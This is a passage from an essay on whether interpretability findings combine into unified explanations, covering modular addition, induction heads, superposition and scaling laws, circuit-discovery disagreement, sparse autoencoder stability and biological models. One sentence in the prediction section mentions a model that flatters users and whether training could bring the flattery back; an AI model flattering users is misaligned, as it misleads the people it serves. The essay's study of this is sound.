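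Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was constant. Both had learned the task, so the researchers distinguished the two algorithms by the networks' detailed scores rather than their accuracy. When they isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's components also favored the Pizza, because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can easily compute. This is mosaic reasoning much as Craver describes it, since findings about the parts and about the scores jointly favored one mechanism.

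The conclusion about the other network has held up less well. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined 703 trained networks, grouping neurons by frequency and analyzing each group as a whole. In networks with ordinary attention, they found the same flat disc of midpoints as in the supposed Pizzas. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, even in a model that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The clear difference that Zhong and colleagues measured between the two networks' scores still needs an explanation, but it probably does not come from different representations in the first layer.

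One design produced a different shape. When a network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The disc is a linear projection of that torus, so the two shapes belong to one family.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for unity at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 must be 14, because each remainder narrows the choice to a small set and only 14 is in both. A prime modulus like 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but a neuron with a given frequency still responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle. The network combines several frequencies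 to find the only answer that fits all the sets.

This template covers both the Clock and the Pizza, so it restricts the circuit less than either does, which makes it less stringent in Kitcher's terms. But it does predict that the number of frequencies will grow roughly with the logarithm of *p*, so squaring *p* should only double that number. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for several designs. The exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding of the inputs, which learn nearly every frequency. For the other designs, the template is a good candidate for one of Levy's recurring patterns, although the evidence comes from a single task.

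### Deriving the features from the training rule

All of these researchers began with trained networks and worked backward. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, went the other way and derived the waves from the training rule. They studied networks with two layers and very small starting weights, in which each neuron squares its input. At first every neuron is "dormant", with almost no effect on the output. A dormant neuron changes direction much faster than it grows, and it turns so as to increase its *utility*:

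utility = average over the inputs of (the neuron's output × the remaining error).

The neuron thus comes to point in the direction that would most reduce the network's remaining error. Eventually it grows large enough to make the loss drop, and the remaining dormant neurons then respond to the new error.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues proved that utility is highest when a neuron's weights form a cosine wave with a single frequency, the strongest in the code that represents the numbers. Once a group of neurons has learned that frequency, it disappears from the error and the next strongest takes its place. If the frequencies have strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the loss after *n* of them is

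(*s*²ₙ₊₁ + *s*²ₙ₊₂ + …) / *p*.

One of their experiments used three frequencies, with *p* = 20 and strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives an initial loss of 6.56, which falls to 1.56, 0.31 and then 0 as the network learns each frequency. The maximum utility is proportional to the cube of the strength, so each frequency has an eighth of the utility of the one before and takes much longer to emerge. The trained network learned the frequencies in the predicted order.

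This comes close to a reduction in Nagel's sense. A "feature" is defined precisely here as a wave in a neuron's weights, and its appearance follows from the equations of training. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) comes even closer. It derives the result for a version of the task that uses complex numbers, as a corollary of a more general theorem about training.

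Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the derivation to any finite *group*, a set of reversible operations that one can carry out in succession. The rotations and reflections of a triangle form a group, for example, and for them the order matters. The building blocks that replace the waves are called irreducible representations, and they can have more than one dimension. Given a sequence of *m* operations, the network has to predict the combined result. With the usual one-hot code, which gives every element of the group its own input unit, the theory predicts that the network will learn low-dimensional building blocks first. For blocks that are otherwise alike, the one-dimensional block's advantage in utility over a two-dimensional one is a factor of

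2^((*m* − 1)/2).

This is only 1.4 for two operations, but 4 for five and almost 23 for ten. Bilal Chughtai and co-workers suspected such an order in 2023 but found it hard to confirm in experiments with two operations. The theory explains this difficulty and implies that experiments should use longer sequences, where Marchetti and colleagues found a much clearer effect. Here the theory of training constrained what researchers should expect to find inside the network.

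The derivation also shows that a two-layer network may be a poor choice for long sequences. To combine *m* numbers modulo *p* exactly, it needs about (*m* + 1) × 2^(*m* − 1) × *p*/2 neurons, rounding *p*/2 down. For *p* = 7, that is 18 neurons for two numbers and 16,896 for ten. A recurrent network, which takes in one number at a time, can do it with a width that does not depend on *m*. Marchetti and colleagues prove that such a solution exists. They do not prove that training will find it, although one of their recurrent networks did develop a similar structure.

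These proofs do not yet explain the experiments of 2023. Kunin and colleagues trained on every possible pair, so there were no unseen pairs on which to observe grokking. The one-hot code also gives all frequencies the same strength, so a theory that ranks them by strength cannot predict which ones a network will use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) address both problems for two-layer networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They prove that the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. Several frequencies grow within each neuron, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others.

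He and colleagues also revise the explanation of grokking. In their account, the same competition between frequencies occurs during memorization, but the missing pairs distort it. Weight decay then removes the resulting noise in two further stages. If this account is correct, Nanda and colleagues distinguished too sharply between a memorized solution and a separate circuit, even though their measurements were sound.

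Modular addition supports both the mosaic and the single-theory view. Interpretability researchers found the waves before theorists derived them, which fits the mosaic. But as with LTP, a roundabout history does not rule out a reduction, and theorists have now derived the waves for the simplest networks. Their derivation starts from an exact description of the data, since the rule *a* + *b* determines every example. Modular addition is therefore the case that most favors a single theory but also an unusually easy one, because theorists have no such rule for English text.

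### Induction heads and two kinds of in-context learning

Language models are a harder test. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, an *induction head* attends to the word that followed "Ada" the first time and makes "Lovelace" more likely. Because the head relies on repetition, it also works for names that never appeared in the training data. It may therefore contribute to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text without changing its weights.

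*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) connected induction heads to in-context learning in two ways. The heads form during a fairly short period of training, and in-context learning improves abruptly in that same period. This timing made it more probable that the heads cause the improvement, but it equally supports anything else that develops then. Knocking out the heads was a better test. In small attention-only models, this removed almost all in-context learning from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training.

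The researchers considered their evidence for models that also have MLP layers only suggestive. In attention-only models, in-context learning is essentially a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head shows how much it adds. MLP layers can combine signals in other ways. If a head contributes 3, an MLP layer contributes 2, and the effect is their product, 6, then removing either one eliminates the whole effect. The two losses add up to 12, twice the actual effect.

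Later ablation studies also examined *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared them with induction heads by replacing a head's output with its average. The top 2% of each kind overlapped little, but heads of one kind tended to score fairly high on the other measure too, so removing the best induction heads could also remove some good function-vector heads. To avoid this, when removing heads of one kind, the researchers skipped any in the top 2% of the other. They found that function-vector heads matter most for *few-shot learning*, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

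Removing heads can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to what those heads do. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) therefore includes a control that silences the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. Without this control, a drop in performance would not show that induction heads matter more than other heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) adds that the answer depends on both the model and the task. It compares an ordinary language model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers more than once. In all three, losing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than losing induction heads did. But in the grown and looped models, losing induction heads hurt ordinary text prediction more later in the text. Losing function-vector heads did more harm near the beginning, after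 the first few tokens, but that harm soon leveled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. Both models also depended on induction heads more than the ordinary one did.

The disagreement with the 2022 study is therefore smaller than it first appears. "In-context learning" can mean picking up a task from examples, or it can mean predicting a text better as more of it becomes available. The 2022 study mainly measured the second. Treating the two as one phenomenon resembles the lumping error that Craver saw in research on memory. Findings about the heads constrained the higher-level account by giving researchers a reason to split the phenomenon, and the split then constrained work at the lower level by narrowing the search for the heads responsible for each part.

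The evidence from training may also need reinterpreting. Many heads perform both functions to some degree, so some might begin as induction heads and later become function-vector heads. The sudden improvement could then coincide with the formation of induction heads even if function-vector heads contribute most to few-shot performance in the finished model. Following individual heads through training would test this.

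No theory of training predicts any of this for real language models. Kunin and colleagues applied their approach to a simplified transformer that learns to fit a line to the examples in its prompt. As the theory predicts, the transformer first learns the directions along which the data vary most, and the loss drops as it learns each one. But its only nonlinear operation is multiplying its inputs together, and the task does not involve copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. For now, the evidence from induction heads clearly supports the mosaic view. Researchers have learned most of what they know about these heads by combining ablations, behavioral measurements and the timing of events during training.

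### From overlapping features to the loss of a large model

In both cases so far, researchers connected particular parts with a particular skill. A scaling law concerns the average loss of an entire family of models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that even this average depends heavily on one detail of representation, how strongly features overlap in superposition.

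They used a toy model in which they could compare two situations. In *weak* superposition, the model represents only the most common features, without interference, and ignores the rest. The loss then depends on how common the ignored features are. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1. If a model with *d* dimensions represents the first *d* features, the missing ones add up to roughly

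1/(*d* + 1)^*a* + 1/(*d* + 2)^*a* + … ≈ *d*^(1 − *a*)/(*a* − 1).

The loss falls as a power of *d*, but the exponent comes from the data.

In *strong* superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The overlap of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If the first axis points along one feature, that feature's overlap with another is the other feature's first coordinate. The squares of the other feature's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and if it points in a random direction, they all have the same average, 1/*d*. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore halves both the average squared overlap and the loss.

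| How fast feature frequencies fall | Loss after doubling *d*, weak superposition | Loss after doubling *d*, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.2 | 87% | 50% |
| *a* = 1.5 | 71% | 50% |
| *a* = 2 | 50% | 50% |

The last column explains the word "robust" in the title. Under strong superposition, the loss is inversely proportional to the model's dimension for a wide range of feature frequencies, so very different data can produce the same exponent.

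Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They found strong superposition in all four, and the models' losses matched the toy model's predictions quantitatively. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind measured in 2022, was also consistent with the predictions. The predicted exponent relates loss to a model's width, but people usually plot loss against the number of weights. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of weights grows roughly as the cube of the width, so halving the part of the loss that depends on width requires twice the width and about eight times as many weights.

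This constraint runs from the representation of features up to the behavior of the whole model. It favors explaining scaling laws by the packing of features over deriving the exponent from the frequencies of patterns in the data, at least where width limits the model. It also partly meets a requirement that Simon and colleagues set for a theory of scaling, because the exponent is derived from geometry, not fitted to the losses. But an exponent near 1 in width is a single number, and other theories might produce it too. The geometry also does not explain how the loss depends on the amount of training data.

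The 2026 results on neurons are compatible with this explanation, because the two can concern different parts of a model. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in the MLP layers have one main function, superposition may be much less common than researchers once thought. But a typical language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens with a residual stream of only a few thousand dimensions, so the directions for those tokens have to overlap even if each MLP neuron has a single function. The neuron findings make it more important to specify which features are in superposition, since the loss could depend on overlap in one part of the model and hardly at all on overlap in another.

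The case fits both views of unity. The derivation is short, mathematical and general, as advocates of learning mechanics would like, but its central assumption is about representations. Interpretability researchers first proposed that assumption, and Liu and colleagues had to check it in real models. The evidence from those models is still correlational, because it shows only that the open models had both strong superposition and the expected losses. A stronger test would be to train language models of the same width with different amounts of overlap and measure how the loss changes.

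## Do findings from different methods concern the same thing?

Nanda and colleagues could combine findings about a network's circuit, training and behavior because they made the measurements on the same network. Neuroscientists usually have to combine results from different laboratories, animals and procedures. Jacqueline Sullivan (2009), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, doubts that such results fit together in the way Craver's mosaic requires. Her argument has four steps:

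1. *Constraints come from laboratories.* Craver writes of fields such as biochemistry constraining a mechanism, but a field has no findings beyond those of the researchers who work in it.
2. *Each laboratory produces the phenomenon by its own protocol*, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The protocol also settles what counts as an instance of memory or LTP in that laboratory.
3. *Mechanisms are sensitive to how researchers set them off.* Craver himself holds that the order, rate and duration of a mechanism's activities matter, so different ways of starting it may well bring about different mechanisms.
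4. *So the results need not combine.* A constraint that holds under one protocol may fail under another. Someone has to show how the results within one field fit together before that field can constrain anything else.

### One molecule under several protocols

Sullivan takes her main evidence from LTP, Craver's own model case, and focuses on one enzyme, ERK, in one part of the hippocampus. ERK helps to activate CREB in some forms of synaptic change. Sullivan had studied ERK in a laboratory for several years. English and Sweatt, Tom O'Dell's group, and Dudek and Fields all investigated its role in hippocampal slices, but they produced LTP in different ways.

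| Laboratory | Stimulation | Total pulses |
|---|---|---|
| English and Sweatt, 1996 | Three sets, ten minutes apart, each with two one-second trains of 100 pulses | 600 |
| O'Dell's group, 2000 | Two pulses a second, while a current kept the receiving cell between 0 and +20 millivolts | 100 |
| Dudek and Fields, 2001 | Ten bursts of four pulses, at five bursts a second, given three times | 120 |

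The first protocol takes more than 20 minutes, and the other two take about a minute or less. These differences affect the enzyme ERK. Dudek and Fields found that the intensity and frequency of stimulation help determine which chemical pathway activates it. In 2003, David Sweatt's laboratory compared three protocols and also found that ERK responded differently to them.

Experiments on whole animals also differ in procedure. In the CREB experiments on social memory, an adult mouse met a young one for two minutes and met it again a day later. Another laboratory allowed four minutes and then presented the familiar mouse together with a new one. Both groups called the result "social recognition memory". The second laboratory blamed differences in procedure when its data disagreed with a third group's, but did not mention such differences when its data agreed with the CREB results. Sullivan objects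 that similar data can come from different processes in the brain.

She expects the variety to persist because researchers have good reasons for it. A simple, artificial protocol makes it easier to decide between hypotheses about what happens in the laboratory, while a more natural one makes the conclusion more likely to hold outside the laboratory too. Researchers weigh these aims differently, and nobody discourages them from doing so.

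### How much damage the objection does

The first premise is true but poses little problem for Craver, because he defines a constraint as a *finding*, and one laboratory's finding can make a mechanism more or less probable. The table supports the second premise, and the experiments that compared protocols support the third, at least for ERK.

The last step is weaker because the premises imply only that results need not combine, and many of them still could. Sullivan allows that research on one form of LTP can suggest testable hypotheses about another.

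An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose two mechanisms are equally probable in laboratory B. Laboratory A reports a result that has a probability of 0.8 under one mechanism and 0.2 under the other. If *q* is the probability that both laboratories are studying the same mechanism, and A's result is otherwise irrelevant to B, the favored mechanism now has a probability in B of

0.5 + 0.3*q*.

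With *q* = 1 this is 0.8, with *q* = 0.5 it is 0.65, and with *q* = 0 it stays at 0.5. A difference in protocol therefore makes a result weaker evidence elsewhere, but the result provides no evidence there only if the mechanisms are certain to differ.

Researchers can estimate *q* by running several protocols in one laboratory, as Sweatt's group did. If a result holds across protocols, that is evidence of a shared mechanism. If it doesn't, they have learned how the mechanism depends on its input, which is also a constraint. The best evidence for Sullivan's third premise comes from experiments of this kind.

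Sullivan's later essay *Long-term potentiation* discusses a criterion Craver described in 2002, by which a supposed kind is really two kinds if its instances have two distinct mechanisms. Researchers followed it when they separated memory for facts and events from memory for skills. By this criterion, if ERK's role differs enough between protocols, there are several kinds of LTP, and each should have its own mosaic.

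If the criterion were applied strictly, it would make every animal a separate kind, because no two hippocampi are exactly alike. Craver therefore argued in 2009 that researchers also have to judge how much detail matters for their purpose. Bliss and Lømo made such a judgment in their 1973 paper when they used some trains of 10 to 20 pulses per second and others of 100 per second, and treated the results as one phenomenon.

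This reply is reasonable, but it makes mosaic unity depend on an agreement that researchers may not have reached. In 2009 Sullivan wrote that unity would require either a deliberate effort to make protocols consistent or something in experimental practice that had the same effect, and she saw neither in LTP research. So her objection is stronger against the claim that neuroscience already has mosaic unity than against the claim that it could have it.

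### Many methods, one network

People who study artificial networks can avoid several of these difficulties. LTP changes a slice, so researchers cannot test another protocol on it from the same starting state. But they can copy an artificial network's weights exactly, give every copy the same prompts and record every activation. If two methods still give conflicting results, differences between animals or tissues cannot be the reason.

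Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, made such a comparison on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To find a circuit for this task, researchers have to choose what to replace the signal on a connection with (zero, its average or its value on another prompt), how to measure the change in the output, and how large that change must be to keep the connection.

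Mahale took every option from published software and combined them in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A standard measure of the overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one.

If two circuits have 200 connections each and share 100, the overlap is 100/300, or 0.33. The median overlap between pairs in this experiment was 0.04.

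Mahale wanted to know whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. He used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behavior to early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to late layers. Agreeing on a single setting did not reduce this disagreement much.

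| What researchers hold fixed | Pairs of circuits that give different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The measure of change in the output | 59.4% |
| The replacement for a removed signal | 70.1% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last row shows that much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. In this experiment, 2,492 circuits had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000. Even if a small circuit lies entirely inside a large one, their overlap is only 0.001, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. But the remaining 27% is still a lot of disagreement about something as basic as which parts of the network do the computation.

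Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured the effect of single connections exactly. In GPT-2 small, a connection's effect often varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a popular fast approximation, the variation was larger than the average. They then resampled the same data 100 times and used each resample to search for a circuit. The average overlap between two of these circuits, across three models and three tasks, was 0.56.

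Changing the method could matter even more. In a small Llama model, two settings produced circuits for comparing years, and their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, but they shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a similar case in the task with names. One method recovered the attention heads identified in earlier research, while another found a circuit that contained none of them but was equally faithful to the model's behavior.

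Some of these results may differ because the experiments address different questions. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input and found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise. They note that changing the amount of noise changes the question, because the parts that matter for a small disturbance may not matter for a large one. Sullivan's second premise therefore applies to networks too, since the method helps define the phenomenon even when the network and the prompts are identical.

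### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

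In the largest model, only 15% of all the connections found appeared in every condition. This is weak evidence that the circuits specialized, because two searches within the same band overlapped little more (0.39 on average) than searches in different bands (0.37). The researchers then added the connections found for only one band to the common core and tested the result on every band. The added connections helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as the band they were found for. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

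A negative result like this could also mean that the tests were too weak to find a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". In six of these models, direct interventions confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. The tests that had given the negative result correctly found two different computations in these models.

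They also found that a common way of checking circuits overstates their accuracy. It keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search had rejected, and this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A team that checks its circuit this way may be testing a much larger part of the network than the one it describes.

Mahale considered the possibility that the many circuits for names also shared one computation, and rejected it. The circuits agreed on 60% of the prompts about whether the answer was right or wrong, but a statistic called Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

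kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This is weaker evidence than it appears. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so a low kappa shows mainly that they make their few mistakes on different prompts. If the choice is between two names, the circuits with 51% accuracy barely do better than guessing, so they are poor candidates for explaining the task. In the copying study, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

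The two studies are therefore compatible. Mahale's results are a good reason not to treat the output of one search as *the* mechanism, and Bayat Makou and colleagues show how researchers can check whether several outputs share a mechanism. But Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly used one search method and varied its inputs, and neither study covers large models or complicated tasks. They found a common mechanism for copying, but there may not be one for names.

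### Features from different random starts

Sparse autoencoders add another source of disagreement to the dispute over neurons and features, because each one starts from random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

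On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Roughly half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features but did not eliminate them. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features also more often concerned superficial properties, such as word fragments.

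Although the unstable features differed from one dictionary to the next, together they occupied largely the same region of activation space. Two dictionaries may divide the same region along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known features to show that this can happen. Autoencoders reliably recovered the 80 features that pointed in independent directions. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and each reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that all unstable features in GPT-2 have the same origin.

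They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, but very few of the features were stable. Comparing dictionaries revealed a problem that researchers would have missed by only asking whether the features made sense. This is both worrying and encouraging for the mosaic view, because two teams with different dictionaries may not be able to compare individual features but can still compare the regions those features occupy.

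### Several explanations that all fit

Better agreement between methods would not help if the evidence fits several explanations equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

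A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could instead check whether only the first is true or only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so experiments on those steps should be able to tell them apart.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then asked what their parts did. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. Next, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

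Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way but describe different algorithms, or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Such explanations answer the same question. This problem differs from Sullivan's because the phenomenon and the standards are both fixed.

A network with two true-or-false inputs has only four possible input combinations, so its behavior provides little evidence for telling the explanations apart. But Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with the size of the network. Craver's account can accommodate this, because a constraint only has to narrow the space of mechanisms and may leave several. Researchers could then look for another kind of evidence, such as how the network developed during training,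 but they should not present one surviving explanation as the only one.

### Five principles for combining findings

Zhimin Hu and colleagues wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to help researchers turn local findings into cumulative knowledge. They start with a warning that every conclusion about a mechanism depends partly on how researchers measured it, and then give five principles:

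- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
- Distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does.
- After finding out what the parts do, find out how they depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

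The last principle leads back to the first, so researchers may go through the list several times. One example is Gerasimov and colleagues' work, which suggests moving from individual features to the regions they occupy.

When researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The two results seem to conflict over whether the bird needs the region to sing. They differ because sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, which have time to recover after permanent damage. Both experiments therefore constrain the same explanation, although neither would have been enough alone.

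This partly answers Sullivan. In warning about measurement, Hu and colleagues accept her premise that the method affects the result, and searching for what stays the same lets researchers find out how far that effect extends. But Hu and colleagues do not say how much has to stay the same for two laboratories to count as studying one mechanism. They also let each study address only some of the principles, so two teams could follow the advice and still produce results that nobody can compare.

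Proposals for common reporting come closer to the consistency that Sullivan asked for. Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating every search on at least 100 resamples of the data and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Mahale proposes that researchers list all the settings a competent analyst could defend and report what share of them lead to the same statement. Mahale's most lenient standard required 80%, but the circuits for names reached 41%. Under either proposal, teams could keep using different protocols but would have to show how much their conclusions depend on the choice of protocol.

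The search for what stays the same also needs a limit, because researchers can almost always find something in common if they describe it loosely enough. All the protocols in Sullivan's table strengthen a synapse, but that rules out almost no hypotheses about ERK. The common core of the copying circuits is more informative because it consists of particular connections, and the connections specific to one band could not copy a single word without it.

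## Is piecemeal unity enough for prediction?

Researchers can agree on a mechanism and still fail to predict what the system will do next. If several methods find the same circuit for copying words, for example, a company still doesn't know how its next model will behave. How much a piecemeal science can predict depends on the target, and for neural networks there are at least four:

- *The effect of an intervention* on a network that researchers have studied, such as silencing some of its neurons.
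- *Behavior on unfamiliar inputs*, which differ from the ones used to study the network.
- *The outcome of a new training run*, before anyone carries it out.
- *An aggregate*, such as the average loss over a large amount of text.

Success at predicting one target does not carry over to the others. A developer might forecast the next model's loss very accurately without knowing whether it will flatter users. Another might know which neurons to silence to stop the flattery in today's model, but not whether further training will bring it back.

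### Why an explanation may not predict

The philosopher David Danks has a definition of constraint, quoted by Miłkowski, that helps describe the gap. One theory constrains another if how far the first has some virtue, such as truth or predictive accuracy, matters for how far the second has it. Two theories can therefore constrain each other with respect to one virtue but not another. Craver's definition concerns truth, because it is about which mechanism a system really has.

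A science can be well unified with respect to truth but poorly unified with respect to prediction. For example, whether the "Texas" neurons contribute to the answer "Austin" affects whether an explanation of that answer is true, but not how accurate a scaling law is. The infinite-width theory behind learning-rate transfer is not literally true of any real network, but engineers who rely on it need its predictions to be accurate.

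A piecemeal explanation may not predict what a network does with an unfamiliar input, partly because it covers the parts that mattered in the cases researchers studied, and the new input may involve others. Parts also interact. A mechanism with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, and the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion. Most of these pairs probably don't matter, but researchers can't find out which ones do by studying each neuron separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* adds that when researchers remove an attention head, later components partly compensate, and that the amount of compensation varies between inputs. An effect measured on one input may therefore be larger or smaller on the next.

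Errors also accumulate. If a prediction depends on ten steps, each correct 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten steps are correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For all ten to be correct 90% of the time, each step would have to be about 99% reliable. If the same difficult inputs instead caused the errors at every step, all ten would be correct 90% of the time.

Averages are easier to predict because independent errors partly cancel. The average of 10,000 such errors is typically 100 times smaller than a single one. This may help to explain why learning mechanics has done best with properties of whole networks.

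### A bacterium and a fly

Biologists have tried to turn assembled findings into predictions on a large scale. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a computer model of an entire cell of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. They built 28 submodels of processes such as metabolism and the copying of DNA, each using the mathematics that suited its process. The submodels share a record of the cell's state, including the number of copies of each molecule. For every simulated second, each submodel runs separately and then updates the record. The parameters came from hundreds of publications, so the model is about as close to a working mosaic as anyone has come.

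To test the model, the team disabled one gene at a time in the simulation and checked whether the cell could still grow and divide. The results agreed with laboratory experiments for 79% of the genes. Simply predicting that every gene is essential would be about as accurate, because earlier experiments had found that about four-fifths of the bacterium's protein-coding genes are essential. But that approach could never identify a nonessential gene, whereas the model distinguished essential from nonessential genes much better than chance.

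The model's errors also helped researchers correct it. In 2013 Covert's group compared simulated and measured growth rates for strains that each had one disrupted gene. They traced some of the disagreements to the model's rates for particular chemical reactions, and new measurements supported the corrected values.

Their later model of *E. coli*, from 2020, showed how hard it can be to combine findings from different laboratories. According to the published measurements, the machinery that makes RNA and proteins was too slow for the cell to divide as fast as real cells do. This supports Sullivan's worry about combining results, but the researchers discovered the conflict by combining them. They also used the combined data to correctly predict how long certain proteins last.

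In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the motion pathways of the fruit fly's visual system. They knew how 64 types of cell in these pathways connect to one another, but not the properties of the individual neurons or synapses. They built an artificial network with the fly's wiring and set the unknown values by training it to detect motion in videos. The activity of its simulated neurons agreed well with results from 26 experimental studies, although they had not trained the network on recordings of neural activity.

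Together, the wiring and the task narrowed the possibilities enough to predict what individual types of cell do. Neither would have been enough alone, because many values of the unknown parameters fit the wiring and many differently wired networks can detect motion. This is one of the best examples of mosaic constraints that also make prediction possible.

The fly model has an advantage over the whole-cell model because training adjusts all its unknown values together, so an error in one can offset an error in another. This helps the model's predictions but makes each value less trustworthy. Motion detection is also a favorable case because researchers can specify the task precisely. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the strategy works better when neurons have few connections, whereas a typical layer of an artificial network connects every unit to every unit in the next.

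### Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a network's activations on familiar inputs reveal how it will treat new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every training string either passed both or failed both. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one, so the string ")(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

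All the networks sorted familiar strings almost perfectly, but they disagreed about strings like ")(". Some followed the counting rule, and others came close to the nesting rule. A few judged a new string only by its first symbol, a shortcut that would have failed on the training data.

Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that tracked where the nesting rule was broken in familiar strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so its absence was less informative about whether a network would follow the rule.

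The study compared ways of predicting a network's rule by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network would rank above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
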